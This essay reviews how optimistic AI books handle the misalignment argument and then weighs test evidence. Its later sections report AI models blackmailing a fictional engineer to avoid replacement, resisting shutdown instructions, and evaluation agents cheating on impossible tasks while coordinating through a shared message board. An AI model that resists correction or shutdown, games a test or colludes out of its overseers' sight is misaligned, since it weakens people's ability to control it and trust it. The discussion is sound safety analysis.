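Neither group is an obvious authority. The superforecasters had proved themselves on questions that were settled within about two years, but this one would not be settled for 78 years. The experts were not a representative sample. According to the tournament's report, as quoted in a comment under the announcement, about 42 percent of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Another commenter points out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. The organisers paid people to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

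The way the organisers asked the question may also have affected the answers. In a separate survey of the public, people who estimated extinction risk as odds gave figures about a million times lower than people who used percentages, a gap as large as that between 5 percent and one in 20 million. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought this would affect experts less because most had already formed a view. A commenter replied that even a much smaller effect would matter.

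These are good reasons to distrust both figures, but they don't make the danger small enough to ignore. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people. If the superforecasters' 2 percent is right, the expected number of deaths is at least 16 million, and at 12 percent it is at least 96 million. Neither percentage measures the risk from misalignment alone, since AI could also kill people by doing what a terrorist asked.

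Rose plays down the 12 percent by noting that 2100 is more than three-quarters of a century away. But the forecasters were asked about any time up to 2100, so the distant date doesn't by itself mean the danger is that far off. If the risk were the same every year, 12 percent over 76 years would come to about 1.7 percent in the first decade. The risk probably isn't that even, and many experts would put less of it in the early years, when systems are weaker.

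### Many small catastrophes

Mollick explains his reasons for changing the subject most clearly in an essay for TIME, which closely follows the last pages of his book. He thinks public conversation about AI concentrates on "the wrong kind of apocalypse". He mentions *Terminator* and *2001* when describing the fear that AI will escape human control, but he doesn't dismiss that fear as science fiction, and he says that discussing it seems important. He objects to what happens when people discuss little else.

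In his view, AI then becomes something that people either build or don't build, and only a few dozen executives and senior officials have any say, so everyone else loses their sense of agency. Meanwhile, managers and teachers are making decisions about AI that will change people's lives, and if they put those decisions off, others will make them. He wants readers to worry about "the many small catastrophes that AI can bring", such as bosses using it for surveillance and schools using it in ways that leave some pupils behind.

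Managers do face the choice Mollick describes. He cites a study in which AI saved workers more than 30 percent of their time on some tasks. If a team of ten saved 30 percent on everything, its manager could dismiss three people and get the same work done, or keep all ten and get about 43 percent more done. Mollick recommends keeping everyone, partly because workers who fear for their jobs will hide how they use AI. The head of a small department can act on this advice right away, and most books on superintelligence offer nothing as immediately practical.

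But Mollick's advice concerns AI systems that do what they are told. When a manager uses AI to spy on employees, the AI is following instructions and the harm comes from the manager's plan. The small catastrophes Mollick describes are mostly misuse and job loss, so preventing all of them would not address the misalignment argument.

There is one exception, though Mollick doesn't seem to make much of it. He thinks the greatest danger to education is that AI will undermine the informal apprenticeship in which beginners learn from experienced colleagues. If AI does the junior work, fewer people will become experts. But he also wants a "human in the loop" to check what AI systems produce, and that person has to know enough to spot mistakes. Losing the apprenticeship would therefore weaken one of the defences against a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also cites research by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua,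 who found that AI made some recruiters lazier, so that they missed good applicants. People who stop paying attention because a system is usually right won't be much of a safeguard when it is wrong.

### The Machine God

Mollick ends with four possible futures. Boston sets them out at some length.

- **As good as it gets.** AI has already reached its limits. Mollick thinks this the least likely outcome, though laws or lawsuits could bring it about. He also thinks it is the one most people are planning for.
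- **Slow growth.** AI improves each year at a pace that lets people adjust, and it transforms one industry after another.
- **Exponential growth.** Companies use AI to build the next generation of AI. Systems a hundred times better than OpenAI's model GPT-4 take over human work, every computer becomes vulnerable to AI hackers, and governments have no time to adapt.
- **The Machine God.** Machines reach general intelligence, and human supremacy ends.

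Ethan Mollick told Knowledge at Wharton that the middle two of the four futures in Co-Intelligence were the most likely, and that he wanted readers to focus on them. He thought computers were unlikely to become sentient, but included the fourth future because "enough serious people" were worried about it. But the misalignment argument, including the paperclip maximiser example in his second chapter, doesn't depend on sentience.

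In a passage that Wink quotes, Mollick describes the two middle futures as a world where AI is everywhere "but very much in human control". That is plausible for slow growth, but for exponential growth it comes close to assuming what he needs to show, because safety writers most expect people to lose control when AI systems build better AI systems faster than governments can react. Mollick places loss of control only in the fourth future, and he gives no mechanism that would stop the third from becoming the fourth.

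His appeal to agency depends on this. He says that in the middle futures people get to decide what AI means for their work and their children, but they can do so only if AI systems accept their decisions. If the misalignment argument is right about systems as capable as those in the third future, people's agency depends partly on alignment, so attention to alignment can't simply be a distraction from agency.

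He has a similar difficulty with regulation. He told Knowledge at Wharton that he favours "fast regulations", which officials would introduce as harms emerge, because too many rules in advance could prevent good uses. Like Hoffman's account of seatbelts, this approach works for faults that people can see and survive. He is less confident in the book. Boston quotes him as writing that regulation will probably not be enough to deal with the full risks.

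### Does talk of catastrophe make people give up?

*Book Review (mini): Co-Intelligence by Ethan Mollick*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is short and mostly friendly. The reviewer enjoys Mollick's writing, recommends the book to people with little experience of AI, and accepts that it can't cover everything. But the reviewer objects to Mollick's reasons for passing over the larger threat, paraphrasing them as uncertainty and disempowerment.

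Uncertainty is a weak reason for Mollick in particular to set the argument aside. He says that nobody knows where AI is heading but still writes a book of advice about it, which is sensible. He could have treated catastrophe the same way, by saying what is known, what isn't, and what a reader might usefully do.

The reviewer concentrates on the other reason, that the danger makes people feel helpless, and replies that it could galvanise them instead. Mollick already asks readers to take part in decisions about AI so that others don't decide for them, and the small dangers and the large one largely involve the same companies. The reviewer adds, as a comparison, that an author can write about air pollution and wildfires without discussing climate change, but that it would be odd to leave climate change out because it is disempowering.

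The comparison is partly right, and Mollick's second chapter supports it. According to Boston, Mollick calls there for citizens to press their governments to coordinate companies and researchers on alignment, and says that public education is vital to success. An author who believes this can't consistently hold that ordinary people can do nothing about the subject. But climate change is a settled fact with familiar remedies, such as voting for a carbon tax or insulating a house. The misalignment argument is still in dispute, and a reader who finds it convincing has fewer obvious ways to help.

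Neither side offers evidence about how readers react. Some people presumably despair when they hear that AI might kill them, and others write to their representatives. Even if Mollick is right about most people, his claim is about the effects of discussing a danger and has no bearing on whether the danger exists.

The better defence of *Co-Intelligence* is that it is a practical guide. Rose takes this view, calling the book a solid explainer for well-informed people who don't know how to use AI, and praising it for not overselling. Somebody who wants help with a lesson plan doesn't need a theory of superintelligence, so Mollick could have left alignment out altogether. He raised it, said he was setting it aside, and gave his reasons. This makes him more open than some of the other optimists, but it also lets readers judge those reasons. If the misalignment argument is correct, his advice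 on using chatbots still holds, but his hopes for a world of exponential growth depend on somebody solving the problem first.

He has kept to this theme. WBUR's *Are we thinking about AI the wrong way?* (2025) reports him as saying that most public conversation about AI still focuses too much on potential catastrophes and too little on making the technology work for people. In Hoffman's four-camp scheme, he would be a bloomer.

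### AI 2041: not in the next twenty years

Lee and Chen set the argument aside by limiting how far ahead their book looks. Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, restricts it to "realistic AI". In a passage quoted by the reviewer Mal Warwick, he defines this as technology that exists or can reasonably be expected to mature within twenty years. Pan, another reader, gives the threshold as a likelihood above 80 percent. Lee is therefore open about the omission, and he also defends it.

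His defence, quoted in Goodreads' *AI 2041 Quotes*, is that AI is unlikely to match human intelligence in every way within twenty years. Deep learning would first have to master creativity, strategic thinking, reasoning, emotions and consciousness, among other things, and Lee guesses that this would take a dozen more breakthroughs as large as deep learning itself. The field has had one in more than sixty years, so a dozen in twenty would require more than 36 times the earlier rate.

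The arithmetic is correct, but the dozen is a guess, and Lee assumes that each missing ability needs its own discovery. Creativity fits that assumption poorly. Three years later, Mollick reported that GPT-4 had outscored all but 9.4 percent of people on a standard creativity test, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. Such tests may measure something narrower than what Lee meant, and Mollick notes that an AI system tends to produce similar ideas each time unless the user prompts it carefully. But companies reached that score mainly by enlarging one kind of network, without a separate breakthrough for creativity.

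Emotions and consciousness, two of the items on Lee's list, are irrelevant to the misalignment argument for the same reason as Mollick's remark about sentience. In a summary of *AI 2041*, Lee stresses that AI has no self-awareness, feelings or compassion, and says that believers in superintelligence forget that somebody would have to teach it common sense and love. An AI system could fall well short of Lee's test for general intelligence and still be good enough at programming and planning to evade correction.

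Lee knows the first step of the misalignment argument, though he doesn't treat it as the start of a larger danger. He writes that AI usually optimises a single goal, most often making money, and he blames this for addictive and polarising social media. He is describing outer misalignment when he says the core of the problem is "the simplicity of the objective function", the score that training is meant to raise. In one of the book's stories, "Isle of Happiness", an Arab magnate tries to make a small group of clients happy, and Wolfe (2022), in *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews AI 2041*, says the attempt mainly shows how hard it is to quantify happiness. Byrnes's question about what to write in the Judge would fit the story well.

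Elsewhere, however, Lee writes that the problems in the book's stories, from bias to autonomous weapons, were "not inflicted by AI, but by humans who use AI maliciously or carelessly". This description covers a badly chosen objective if carelessness includes honest mistakes by competent engineers. But read that way, it offers little reassurance, because engineers will keep making such mistakes.

He expects technology to solve most of the problems it creates. Electricity killed people, and the best answer was to invent the circuit breaker, not to ban electricity. His example for AI is federated learning, which lets a company learn from a user's data while the data stays on devices the user has approved, such as a phone. That could be a good way to protect privacy. For misalignment, the circuit breaker has the same weakness as Hawkins's automatic brake, because a misaligned AI might plan ways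 around a safeguard, which electric current can't do.

Lee also has his own version of Mollick's worry about mood. *Twenty Years From Now* (Parsons, 2021) describes an event where he said that too much negativism could make bad outcomes come true. Yet he expects job losses to peak within five to fifteen years, and he fears that governments may not restrict autonomous weapons until there is a catastrophe. So he doesn't seem to avoid pessimism as such, and the timing explains his silence on loss of control better than fear of a self-fulfilling prophecy does.

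Most of what *AI 2041* promises, such as better diagnosis and safer cars, needs only narrow systems that people can test and replace, so it doesn't require solving alignment for superhuman machines. But it depends on Lee's timetable, because if systems that can evade correction arrive before 2041, the future the book describes will include a danger that he and Chen left out.

### We Are as Gods: unprepared minds

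Diamandis and Kotler can't use that defence, because they think the transformation is already under way. On his website, Kotler introduces *We Are as Gods* by saying that "Abundance is here" and that people can now build artificial minds and rewrite genes. He sees the real question as whether humanity can play god wisely.

According to the Kirkus review of *We Are as Gods*, Diamandis and his coauthor argue that people have built tools of mythic power but are steering them with brains that evolved for life on the savanna. The book offers exercises, drawn from psychology and neuroscience, to help the brain keep up. The steering metaphor assumes that the tools do what people direct them to do, and if they don't, training people to direct them better won't help very much.

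Their most striking evidence has the same gap. Danaylov (2026) recounts in *Steven Kotler on We Are As Gods* how they use Universe 25, an experiment in which John Calhoun gave a colony of mice unlimited food and water, plenty of space and no predators. The population boomed and then collapsed completely, and Calhoun thought something comparable could happen to people. Kotler concludes that abundance without purpose is a crisis of its own. The concern is reasonable, even though people aren't mice, but it only covers what happens while supplies keep coming. The mice depended entirely on Calhoun, who wanted them fed. The misalignment argument is about what would happen to creatures in that position if whoever, or whatever, ran the experiment wanted something else.

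Kotler does warn on his website that "Intelligence without wisdom leads to extinction", but he means human wisdom, and the remedy he discusses with Danaylov is cooperation on a very large scale. Cooperation would also help with alignment, because companies and governments that trusted one another would be freer to slow down and test their systems, but they would still have to work out how to build a system with the right aims.

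Kirkus says that Diamandis and Kotler acknowledge the fears of people like Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk while keeping an optimistic tone. The reviewer also finds the question of who will control these technologies "conspicuously absent". That complaint is about companies and governments, but a safety writer could object more broadly that Diamandis and Kotler assume somebody will be in control. Unlike Lee, who states his time limit, they don't appear to state this assumption.

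Of the five books, this one depends most on alignment succeeding. Kurzweil recommends it in his endorsement as reading for the coming of AGI and the Singularity, and the authors promise abundance from machines about that powerful. If those machines pursued their own aims, there might be no abundance for people to find meaning in.

### Deep Utopia: a solved world

Bostrom asks much the same question as Diamandis and Kotler, what people would live for if they had everything they needed, but he handles the assumption that AI development goes well quite differently. Having described in *Superintelligence* (2014) how it could go wrong, he supposes in *Deep Utopia* that it has gone right. In this "solved world", as he calls it, people have developed superintelligence safely, govern themselves tolerably well, and no longer have any practical problem that needs human effort.

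In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom doesn't claim that a utopia is coming. He argues that if one came, people would face a problem about purpose, and that can be true even if it never comes. A reader who thinks catastrophe much more likely than utopia can therefore accept the whole argument. Bostrom is open about leaving misalignment out, since the book's premise is that AI goes well. He almost certainly hasn't forgotten the danger, because he made the paperclip maximiser famous.

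The book could still mislead someone who read it as a forecast, because a long, detailed description of paradise tends to make paradise seem more likely, whatever the author says about its probability.

Bostrom's question also leads back to alignment. To design a very capable system that serves people well, somebody needs some idea of what serving them well would mean once they have food, health and safety. The magnate on the Isle of Happiness didn't know. If Bostrom is right that the question is hard even for philosophers with plenty of time, engineers should be wary of writing a quick answer into a machine.

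### Brave New Words: a tutor for every pupil

Khan limits *Brave New Words* to education. Its subtitle is about how AI will revolutionise education and why that is a good thing, so readers would have little reason to expect a discussion of superintelligence. His organisation, Khan Academy, has built an AI tutor, Khanmigo, using OpenAI's technology.

The hope behind such tutors goes back to the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom, whom Mollick also discusses. In 1984 Bloom reported that the average pupil with a personal tutor did better than about 98 percent of pupils in an ordinary class, a difference of two standard deviations. Schools couldn't afford a tutor for everyone, and Lim notes in a review of Mollick that no method of teaching groups has consistently matched the result. A cheap AI tutor might come closer, but Bloom's pupils had human tutors, and software may not do as well.

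Khan's promise doesn't depend on solving alignment for machines more capable than people, because a school can withdraw a tutoring program that teaches badly and the program will not resist.

It does require some success with outer misalignment. Mollick expects companies to build AI systems that maximise the time people spend with them, as social media companies already do with their sites. Suppose a company trains an AI tutor on pupils' ratings. Pupils who want to finish their homework may give five stars to a tutor that gives them the answer and three to one that makes them work it out. Training would then favour the first tutor, and the ratings would rise while the pupils learned less. Teachers could discover this by testing pupils without the tutor.

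## Whom the books cite, and which books safety writers answered

Khan could reasonably leave superintelligence out of a book about schools, but authors writing about machines as capable as people had plenty of safety research to draw on. By 2023, Russell, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had all explained the danger in public. A reader can get a first idea of what an author has read by checking the book's index and notes for these six names and for terms such as "misalignment", "instrumental convergence" and "loss of control".

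Even a full count of the names each book cites would not be a fair comparison, because the books provide different reference material. Hawkins provides an index and eight pages of suggested readings, but his contents page lists no endnotes. Mollick provides notes, but his contents page lists no index. A library catalogue entry for *Superagency* records both references and an index. In the table, "not checked" means that the book may or may not cite the person, because a name missing from an excerpt or a review may still be in the index or notes.

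| Book | Alignment researchers named | Works and events cited | The misalignment argument | Most substantial reply by a safety writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Thousand Brains* | Not checked | Asimov's laws of robotics, the sorcerer's apprentice; rest not checked | Explained and answered | Byrnes, more than 4,000 words |
| *AI 2041* | Not checked | Not checked | Mentioned in part; answered only on timing | Not checked |
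| *The Singularity Is Nearer* | Not checked | Asilomar principles, research on eliciting latent knowledge; rest not checked | Partly explained, partly answered | LessWrong review, about 1,100 words |
| *Co-Intelligence* | Bostrom; rest not checked | Paperclip maximiser, 2023 warning by heads of AI companies, forecasts of catastrophe; rest not checked | Explained, then set aside | Effective Altruism Forum review, about 340 words |
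| *Brave New Words* | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| *Deep Utopia* | Not checked; Bostrom is the author | Not checked | Assumed solved | Not checked |
| *Superagency* | None in the introduction; rest not checked | Plato and a 1961 Time report in the introduction; rest not checked | Mentioned in the introduction; rest not checked | None found in one web search |
| *We Are as Gods* | Hinton, according to Kirkus; rest not checked | Psychology and cognitive science in chapter 1; rest not checked | Fears mentioned; chapter on dangers not checked | None found in two web searches |

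The table can help readers trace an author's information to its source, but it can't show whether the author understood or answered that source.

### Naming is not answering

In the passages of chapter 11 that Byrnes quotes, Hawkins doesn't name anyone who holds the view he rejects. He writes of "these concerns" and of a threat that "supposedly arises". Byrnes added the reference to Russell's book. Yet Hawkins states the argument correctly and gives reasons for denying its steps, which many authors who cite their sources well don't do.

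Mollick credits Bostrom with the paperclip maximiser. A commenter on *Book Review (mini): Co-Intelligence by Ethan Mollick* objects that Yudkowsky thought of it first. If the commenter is right, Mollick should correct the credit, but that wouldn't make the story any more or less persuasive.

In *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, an authorised excerpt from the introduction to *Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato attribute the worry about unaligned AI only to "many researchers", without naming any. They give precise sources on other subjects. They quote about a hundred words of Plato, in which Socrates complains that a written text can't answer questions, and they identify the 1961 Time report on automation. The book's notes may well name the researchers.

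Searching for terms can overstate how much a book discusses misalignment. The Kirkus review of *Superagency* says that Hoffman and Beato want to dispel concerns about "ceding control to AI systems", so a search for "control" would probably find plenty of passages, but many might be about people's control of their own lives, not of AI systems. Mollick's chapter "Aligning the Alien" also covers copyright and biased images, so a count of "alignment" there would exaggerate how much he writes about unintended aims.

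Diamandis and Kotler also miss the argument, though they cite a great deal of research. In their first chapter, they describe experiments by the cognitive scientist Dedre Gentner, who asked people questions such as how a solar system is like an atom. She found that people understand unfamiliar things by matching their structure to something familiar. Diamandis and Kotler think modern technology has outrun this ability. When analogies fail, they write, people turn to archetypes such as heroes and villains, and when those fail too, "we imagine the apocalypse". As evidence, they count one notable superhero film in the decade after 1968 and sixty between 2000 and 2010, and point to a similar boom in stories about the end of the world.

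Diamandis and Kotler apply this explanation to fears about AI. They complain that headlines dwell on the threat to the economy, to political stability and to "our very survival", and in the next sentence they bring up the fear that video games will rot people's minds. Their psychology may be right, but explaining why people fear AI doesn't show whether it is dangerous. Chapter 6, "The Dark Side of Abundance", would be the natural place for them to discuss that.

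They also open with quotations from nine technology leaders who promise abundance, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Both men have also warned about AI, and Kirkus reports that the authors acknowledge Musk's fears elsewhere in the book. The opening quotations are therefore weak evidence of whether the people quoted think the technology is safe. Two other optimists, Kurzweil and Hoffman, endorse the book, and chapter 1 repeats Kurzweil's joke that people overlook progress in AI because they keep renaming it.

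### What different sources give a reader

Kurzweil points his readers to a technical research problem, eliciting latent knowledge. The main advantage of citing technical work is that readers can look up what researchers have tried and how far they have got, and judge whether his hopes are reasonable. However, the citation doesn't fill the gaps in his own argument.

Mollick's sources are aimed more at general readers. The paperclip story does contain a mechanism, since a badly chosen goal gives the machine a reason to gather resources, but it leaves out inner misalignment. A reader who knows only this story could easily conclude that nobody would be foolish enough to order unlimited paperclips, and that a more sensible order would remove the danger. The CoinRun experiment is a better answer to that reader because a sensible reward still produced the wrong aim.

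The 2023 warning by the heads of AI companies does not explain how AI would cause harm. It is evidence that well-informed people are worried, but it gives a reader who thinks the company heads are exaggerating to promote their products nothing else to examine. The forecasts Mollick reports do not explain how the harm would happen either, but they estimate the size of the risk, which neither the paperclip story nor an experiment on a platform game can do.

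Kurzweil would rank well above Hawkins on technical sources alone, but Hawkins answers the misalignment argument better. Parts of his answer fail, but Byrnes could identify them only because Hawkins gave reasons that others could check.

### Three unequal reviews

Safety forums have published reviews of at least three of the eight books. Byrnes's *Book review*, of Hawkins's book, appeared on LessWrong and on the AI Alignment Forum, a more specialised site for alignment research. It is more than 4,000 words long, and well over half of it is about the risks of machine intelligence. Byrnes ends by hoping that Hawkins will spend more time on how to install goals in the machines he wants to build.

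The review also started a long discussion. One reader who had just finished *A Thousand Brains* thought its first part was potentially world-changing but called the other two "shallow and wrong" compared with what safety writers had published. Another, who had studied neuroscience because of Hawkins's earlier book, suggested collaborating with Byrnes. A third comment prompted Byrnes to finish an old draft about where human motivations come from, so at least one optimist book led indirectly to new work by a safety researcher.

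*The Singularity Is Nearer by Ray Kurzweil*, a LessWrong review, has one paragraph of about 120 words on existential risk and a longer one on epigenetic clocks, which estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA. The reviewer complains that Kurzweil's chapter doesn't mention Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who has warned about bioterrorism, but doesn't set out any of the arguments Kurzweil supposedly left out. Adding the three names would partly meet the complaint without strengthening Kurzweil's case.

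The review of *Co-Intelligence* on the Effective Altruism Forum is about 340 words long, and roughly half of it disputes Mollick's reasons for passing over the larger danger. The reviewer also disliked his audiobook narration, which a commenter defended.

One web search found no LessWrong reply to *Superagency*, and another found no review of *Co-Intelligence* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI. Two searches on *We Are as Gods* found no reply by a safety writer. Replies may still exist, because these searches were few and didn't cover Transformer, a newsletter on AI, or Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Nobody searched the Effective Altruism Forum systematically. The number of replies to *AI 2041*, *Brave New Words* and *Deep Utopia* is unknown.

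### Why the others drew less

The longest review is Byrnes's reply to Hawkins, who argued more directly with safety writers than the other authors did. This may explain its length, since Hawkins made specific claims that Byrnes could rebut. Reviewers of Mollick and Kurzweil mostly regretted what the books left out, which takes fewer words. But a simpler explanation could be that Byrnes already worked on the safety of brain-like AI. If he had worked in another field, *A Thousand Brains* might not have received a detailed reply either.

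The books' intended audience could explain some of the neglect. The reviewer of *Co-Intelligence* recommends it as a business book, or for people with little experience of AI, and most readers of a safety forum don't fit that description. A safety writer who wanted to persuade the book's audience would do better to publish elsewhere.

Novelty is a plausible explanation in Kurzweil's case. Peter (2005), reviewing the earlier book, *The Singularity Is Near*, on the Bayesian Investor Blog, praised its case that extrapolating trends works better than most other ways of forecasting, and filed the review under "existential risks". Hibbard had attacked the merger argument by the end of 2005. By 2024 a safety writer who disagreed with Kurzweil would have had to repeat much of this earlier discussion. The LessWrong reviewer was also less startled by Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 than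 people had been when he first made it in 1999. A public forecast in 2022 had put the date at 2026, which made Kurzweil look conservative.

In *Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato propose to make AI safe by giving it to billions of people. The proposal was new and fairly specific, and safety writers had good reason to dispute it, so a lack of novelty can't explain why the book attracted so little attention, if it did.

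Some of the attention went to other books, including *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which was widely discussed on the same forums in 2025. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* explains that its author picked up the book because of Alexander's review, then wrote the post after seeing several people wonder how outsiders were reacting. Forum members also answered the book's critics, including the philosopher William MacAskill, in posts such as *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One view in the discussion there is that the chance of an AI takeover is high but perhaps only 1 to 40 percent, and that people should try many partial remedies. This dispute can improve the estimates and plans of people who already take the danger seriously, but it doesn't address a reader of *Superagency* who has been wondering whether the danger is real.

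The forums may also have overlooked a sceptical book about AI, which the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow published on 23 June 2026. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety* challenges his cynicism about the safety movement. The reviewer, a newcomer to the field who had just finished a course on AI strategy, had seen no earlier discussion of the book on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum and wrote the review mainly to start one.

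### Books or conversations

Safety writers and other critics do seem to argue with optimists in person. Harris questioned Hawkins on his own podcast, and Raskin disagreed with Hoffman on Hoffman's. Shapira published ten episodes of *Doom Debates* between 19 February and 25 March 2026. They included conversations with the economist Noah Smith and with Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist who expects AI to take people's jobs but not to kill them. Another episode was a recording of a 2023 debate with the researcher Quintin Pope over whether alignment was already solved. Byrnes also appeared, and explained why he expects the next generation of AI to be less friendly than the chatbot Claude. None of the eight books appears in the ten episode titles, though one of them, *We Are as Gods*, had not yet come out.

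Five weeks of one programme is a small sample, and a debate show naturally invites people to debate. Unlike a reviewer, Raskin was able to get Hoffman to say more about extinction than he had in his introduction. But conversation moves on quickly, and Harris let Hawkins pass over his point about opacity, whereas Byrnes could criticize the same chapter sentence by sentence.

Writers outside the safety field supplied some of the missing criticism. Danaylov says he came to his interview with Kotler prepared to challenge *We Are as Gods*, but the challenge he describes is about what people will live for. The reviewer for Asia Times came closer to the misalignment argument. He liked *Superagency* and was intrigued by the theory that wide use leads to acceptance, but he complained that Hoffman and Beato never say how serious the risk of a "Terminator scenario" is or how best to meet it. He doubted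 that innovation alone would be enough.

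## Do AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them?

How serious the danger is depends partly on whether AI systems acquire goals that nobody gave them and then resist people who try to correct them. When Hawkins and Byrnes disagreed about this, they could only discuss imaginary robots. Researchers have since tested commercial models, and an accident at OpenAI in July 2026 provided more evidence.

### Two predictions

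Hawkins makes the clearest prediction among the optimists, which is that a machine should have no aims that its designers didn't give it. He also considers it improbable that a machine would ignore later orders, and improbable that it could defeat every effort to stop it.

In Kraus's summary, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow AI systems more than they build them, and that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things. They use "want" to describe how a system behaves, whether or not it feels anything. The chess program Stockfish, for example, defends its pieces and lays traps as if it wants to win. They expect that a superintelligence trained to be nice would end up with "strange alien purposes" instead.

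Stockfish supports only part of this, because its makers wanted it to win. A program that pursues its assigned goal very hard is consistent with both predictions, so evidence against Hawkins would have to show an aim the makers didn't intend or resistance they didn't design.

Hawkins's claim that motives come only from designers is general enough to test on present models, though he could object that chatbots are not the kind of intelligent machine he had in mind. Such tests can't settle what a superintelligence would do, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not worried about any existing system.

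### The blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic described an experiment in the system card for Claude Opus 4, its report on the model's abilities and risks. In the set-up, which Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*, the model could read emails implying that it would soon be taken offline and replaced, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic later tested 16 models and found the same problem in other developers' models. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's later account of how it changed its training, gives 96% as Opus 4's highest blackmail rate.

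Hawkins had mentioned blackmail as a way for a machine to gain power, which belongs to his second improbability. The tests show little about gaining power, because the engineer was fictional and the researchers gave the model his secret. They are more relevant to the first improbability, because nobody designed Claude to resist being replaced, but in this setting it usually did. However, resisting replacement isn't quite the same as disobeying an order.

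One objection is that the scenario is contrived. A few emails supplied a threat, a deadline and a means of blackmail, a combination most office assistants never encounter. If such a situation came up once in ten million conversations, a 96% rate would mean about one blackmail attempt in ten million, so the figure doesn't measure how often Claude blackmails people. It does show that a model trained to be helpful and harmless could behave very differently in a situation its training hadn't covered.

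A second objection is that the model was playing a role. The AI learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which resembles the plot of a thriller. A model trained on a lot of fiction might continue the story.

Anthropic's own explanation partly supports this. The company considered whether its later training, which uses rewards to shape the model's conduct, had accidentally encouraged the behaviour, or whether the behaviour came from the earlier training on text and persisted. It now thinks the second cause is largely responsible. Most of its alignment training at the time consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. When researchers ran a smaller version of that training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly and then levelled off.

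Anthropic went further in a post quoted in heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, blaming "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". The experiment with the smaller model isn't enough to establish this by itself, because it shows only that later training failed to remove the behaviour. Another experiment provides better support. Anthropic trained a model on documents about the character it wanted Claude to have, along with stories about AI systems behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the documents had nothing to do with the test scenario. But good stories could help even if bad stories weren't the original cause.

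If Anthropic is right, Hoffman and Beato were wise to ask whether HAL and the Terminator are the right narratives, but for a reason they didn't give. Such stories may frighten the public, but AI systems may also learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave when somebody tries to switch it off.

The Next Web (2026) argues that the victim has no reason to care whether a blackmail letter comes from real self-preservation or a perfect imitation of it. The harm is the same either way, but the distinction matters for predicting when the behaviour will recur. An imitation depends on cues in the scenario, so removing them should end the behaviour, whereas a real aim would carry over into situations that don't resemble a thriller.

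The distinction helps Hawkins less than it might seem to. Whether the model had a motive or only imitated one, the behaviour apparently came from training on text, and no designer chose it. That is the stage of a language model's development that most resembles his map, which was supposed to have no motivations.

### What happened to the later models

Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in this test. Researchers first trained a model on situations very like the test, using only answers in which it had behaved well. This only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the same answers to include the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Because these examples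 were less like the test, the improvement is more likely to extend to other situations.

This is encouraging for optimists because developers changed a model's behavior without having to foresee every situation. It also fits Byrnes's prediction that designers would have to work to prevent resistance, whereas Hawkins's account implies there should have been no resistance to remove.

A perfect score on one test is limited evidence of safety. After training on similar scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. A model could also do well by recognising the scenario, which has become famous. Anthropic says its audits can't yet rule out cases in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

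Anthropic, judging its own product, rated the risk from misalignment as "low" in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5. A risk can be low because a model has good aims or because it couldn't do much damage with bad ones, so readers can't tell from the rating alone whether Hawkins is right about motives.

### The shutdown tests

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Hawkins's first improbability more directly. It gave models a task and then told them to shut down. A model that refused would be following its first order and ignoring a later one. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, the models that resisted included Google's Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4.

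The press discussed the result as a possible "survival drive". According to BlueDot's account of an attempt to replicate the test, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a more ordinary explanation, that the instructions were ambiguous. When a model is told to finish a task and also to allow a shutdown, it is unclear which instruction takes priority. An office worker with a report due at five might postpone a computer restart to finish it, without fearing death. The replication was a one-week project by one participant, which is very little time for choosing between the two explanations.

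The DeepMind explanation is a good reason to doubt that the models valued their own survival. It is weaker support for Hawkins, because the coffee robot in Byrnes's example doesn't value survival either. Palisade's models apparently avoided being shut down so that they could complete their task, so they resembled the coffee robot whether or not the wording was clear.

If careful wording reliably removes the resistance, the remedy is easy, and Hawkins would be right that designers can choose whether a machine accepts later orders. He would still be wrong about the default, because somebody would have to remember to put the shutdown order first in every system that might need stopping.

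None of these models could have defeated a determined effort to switch it off, so the tests don't bear on Hawkins's second improbability.

### July 2026: the agents and the scorer

The Hugging Face incident began as an OpenAI test of how well its models could attack computer systems, not of whether they would misbehave. OpenAI gave a set of 898 tasks, called ExploitGym, to tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that act on their own and can use software tools. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without access to the open internet. Its instructions were to break into a particular program using a particular flaw, and they included a warning that any other approach would fail.

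Some of the tasks were impossible, which OpenAI hadn't intended. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them started leaving messages for others in a shared internal service. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents eventually used the service as a message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

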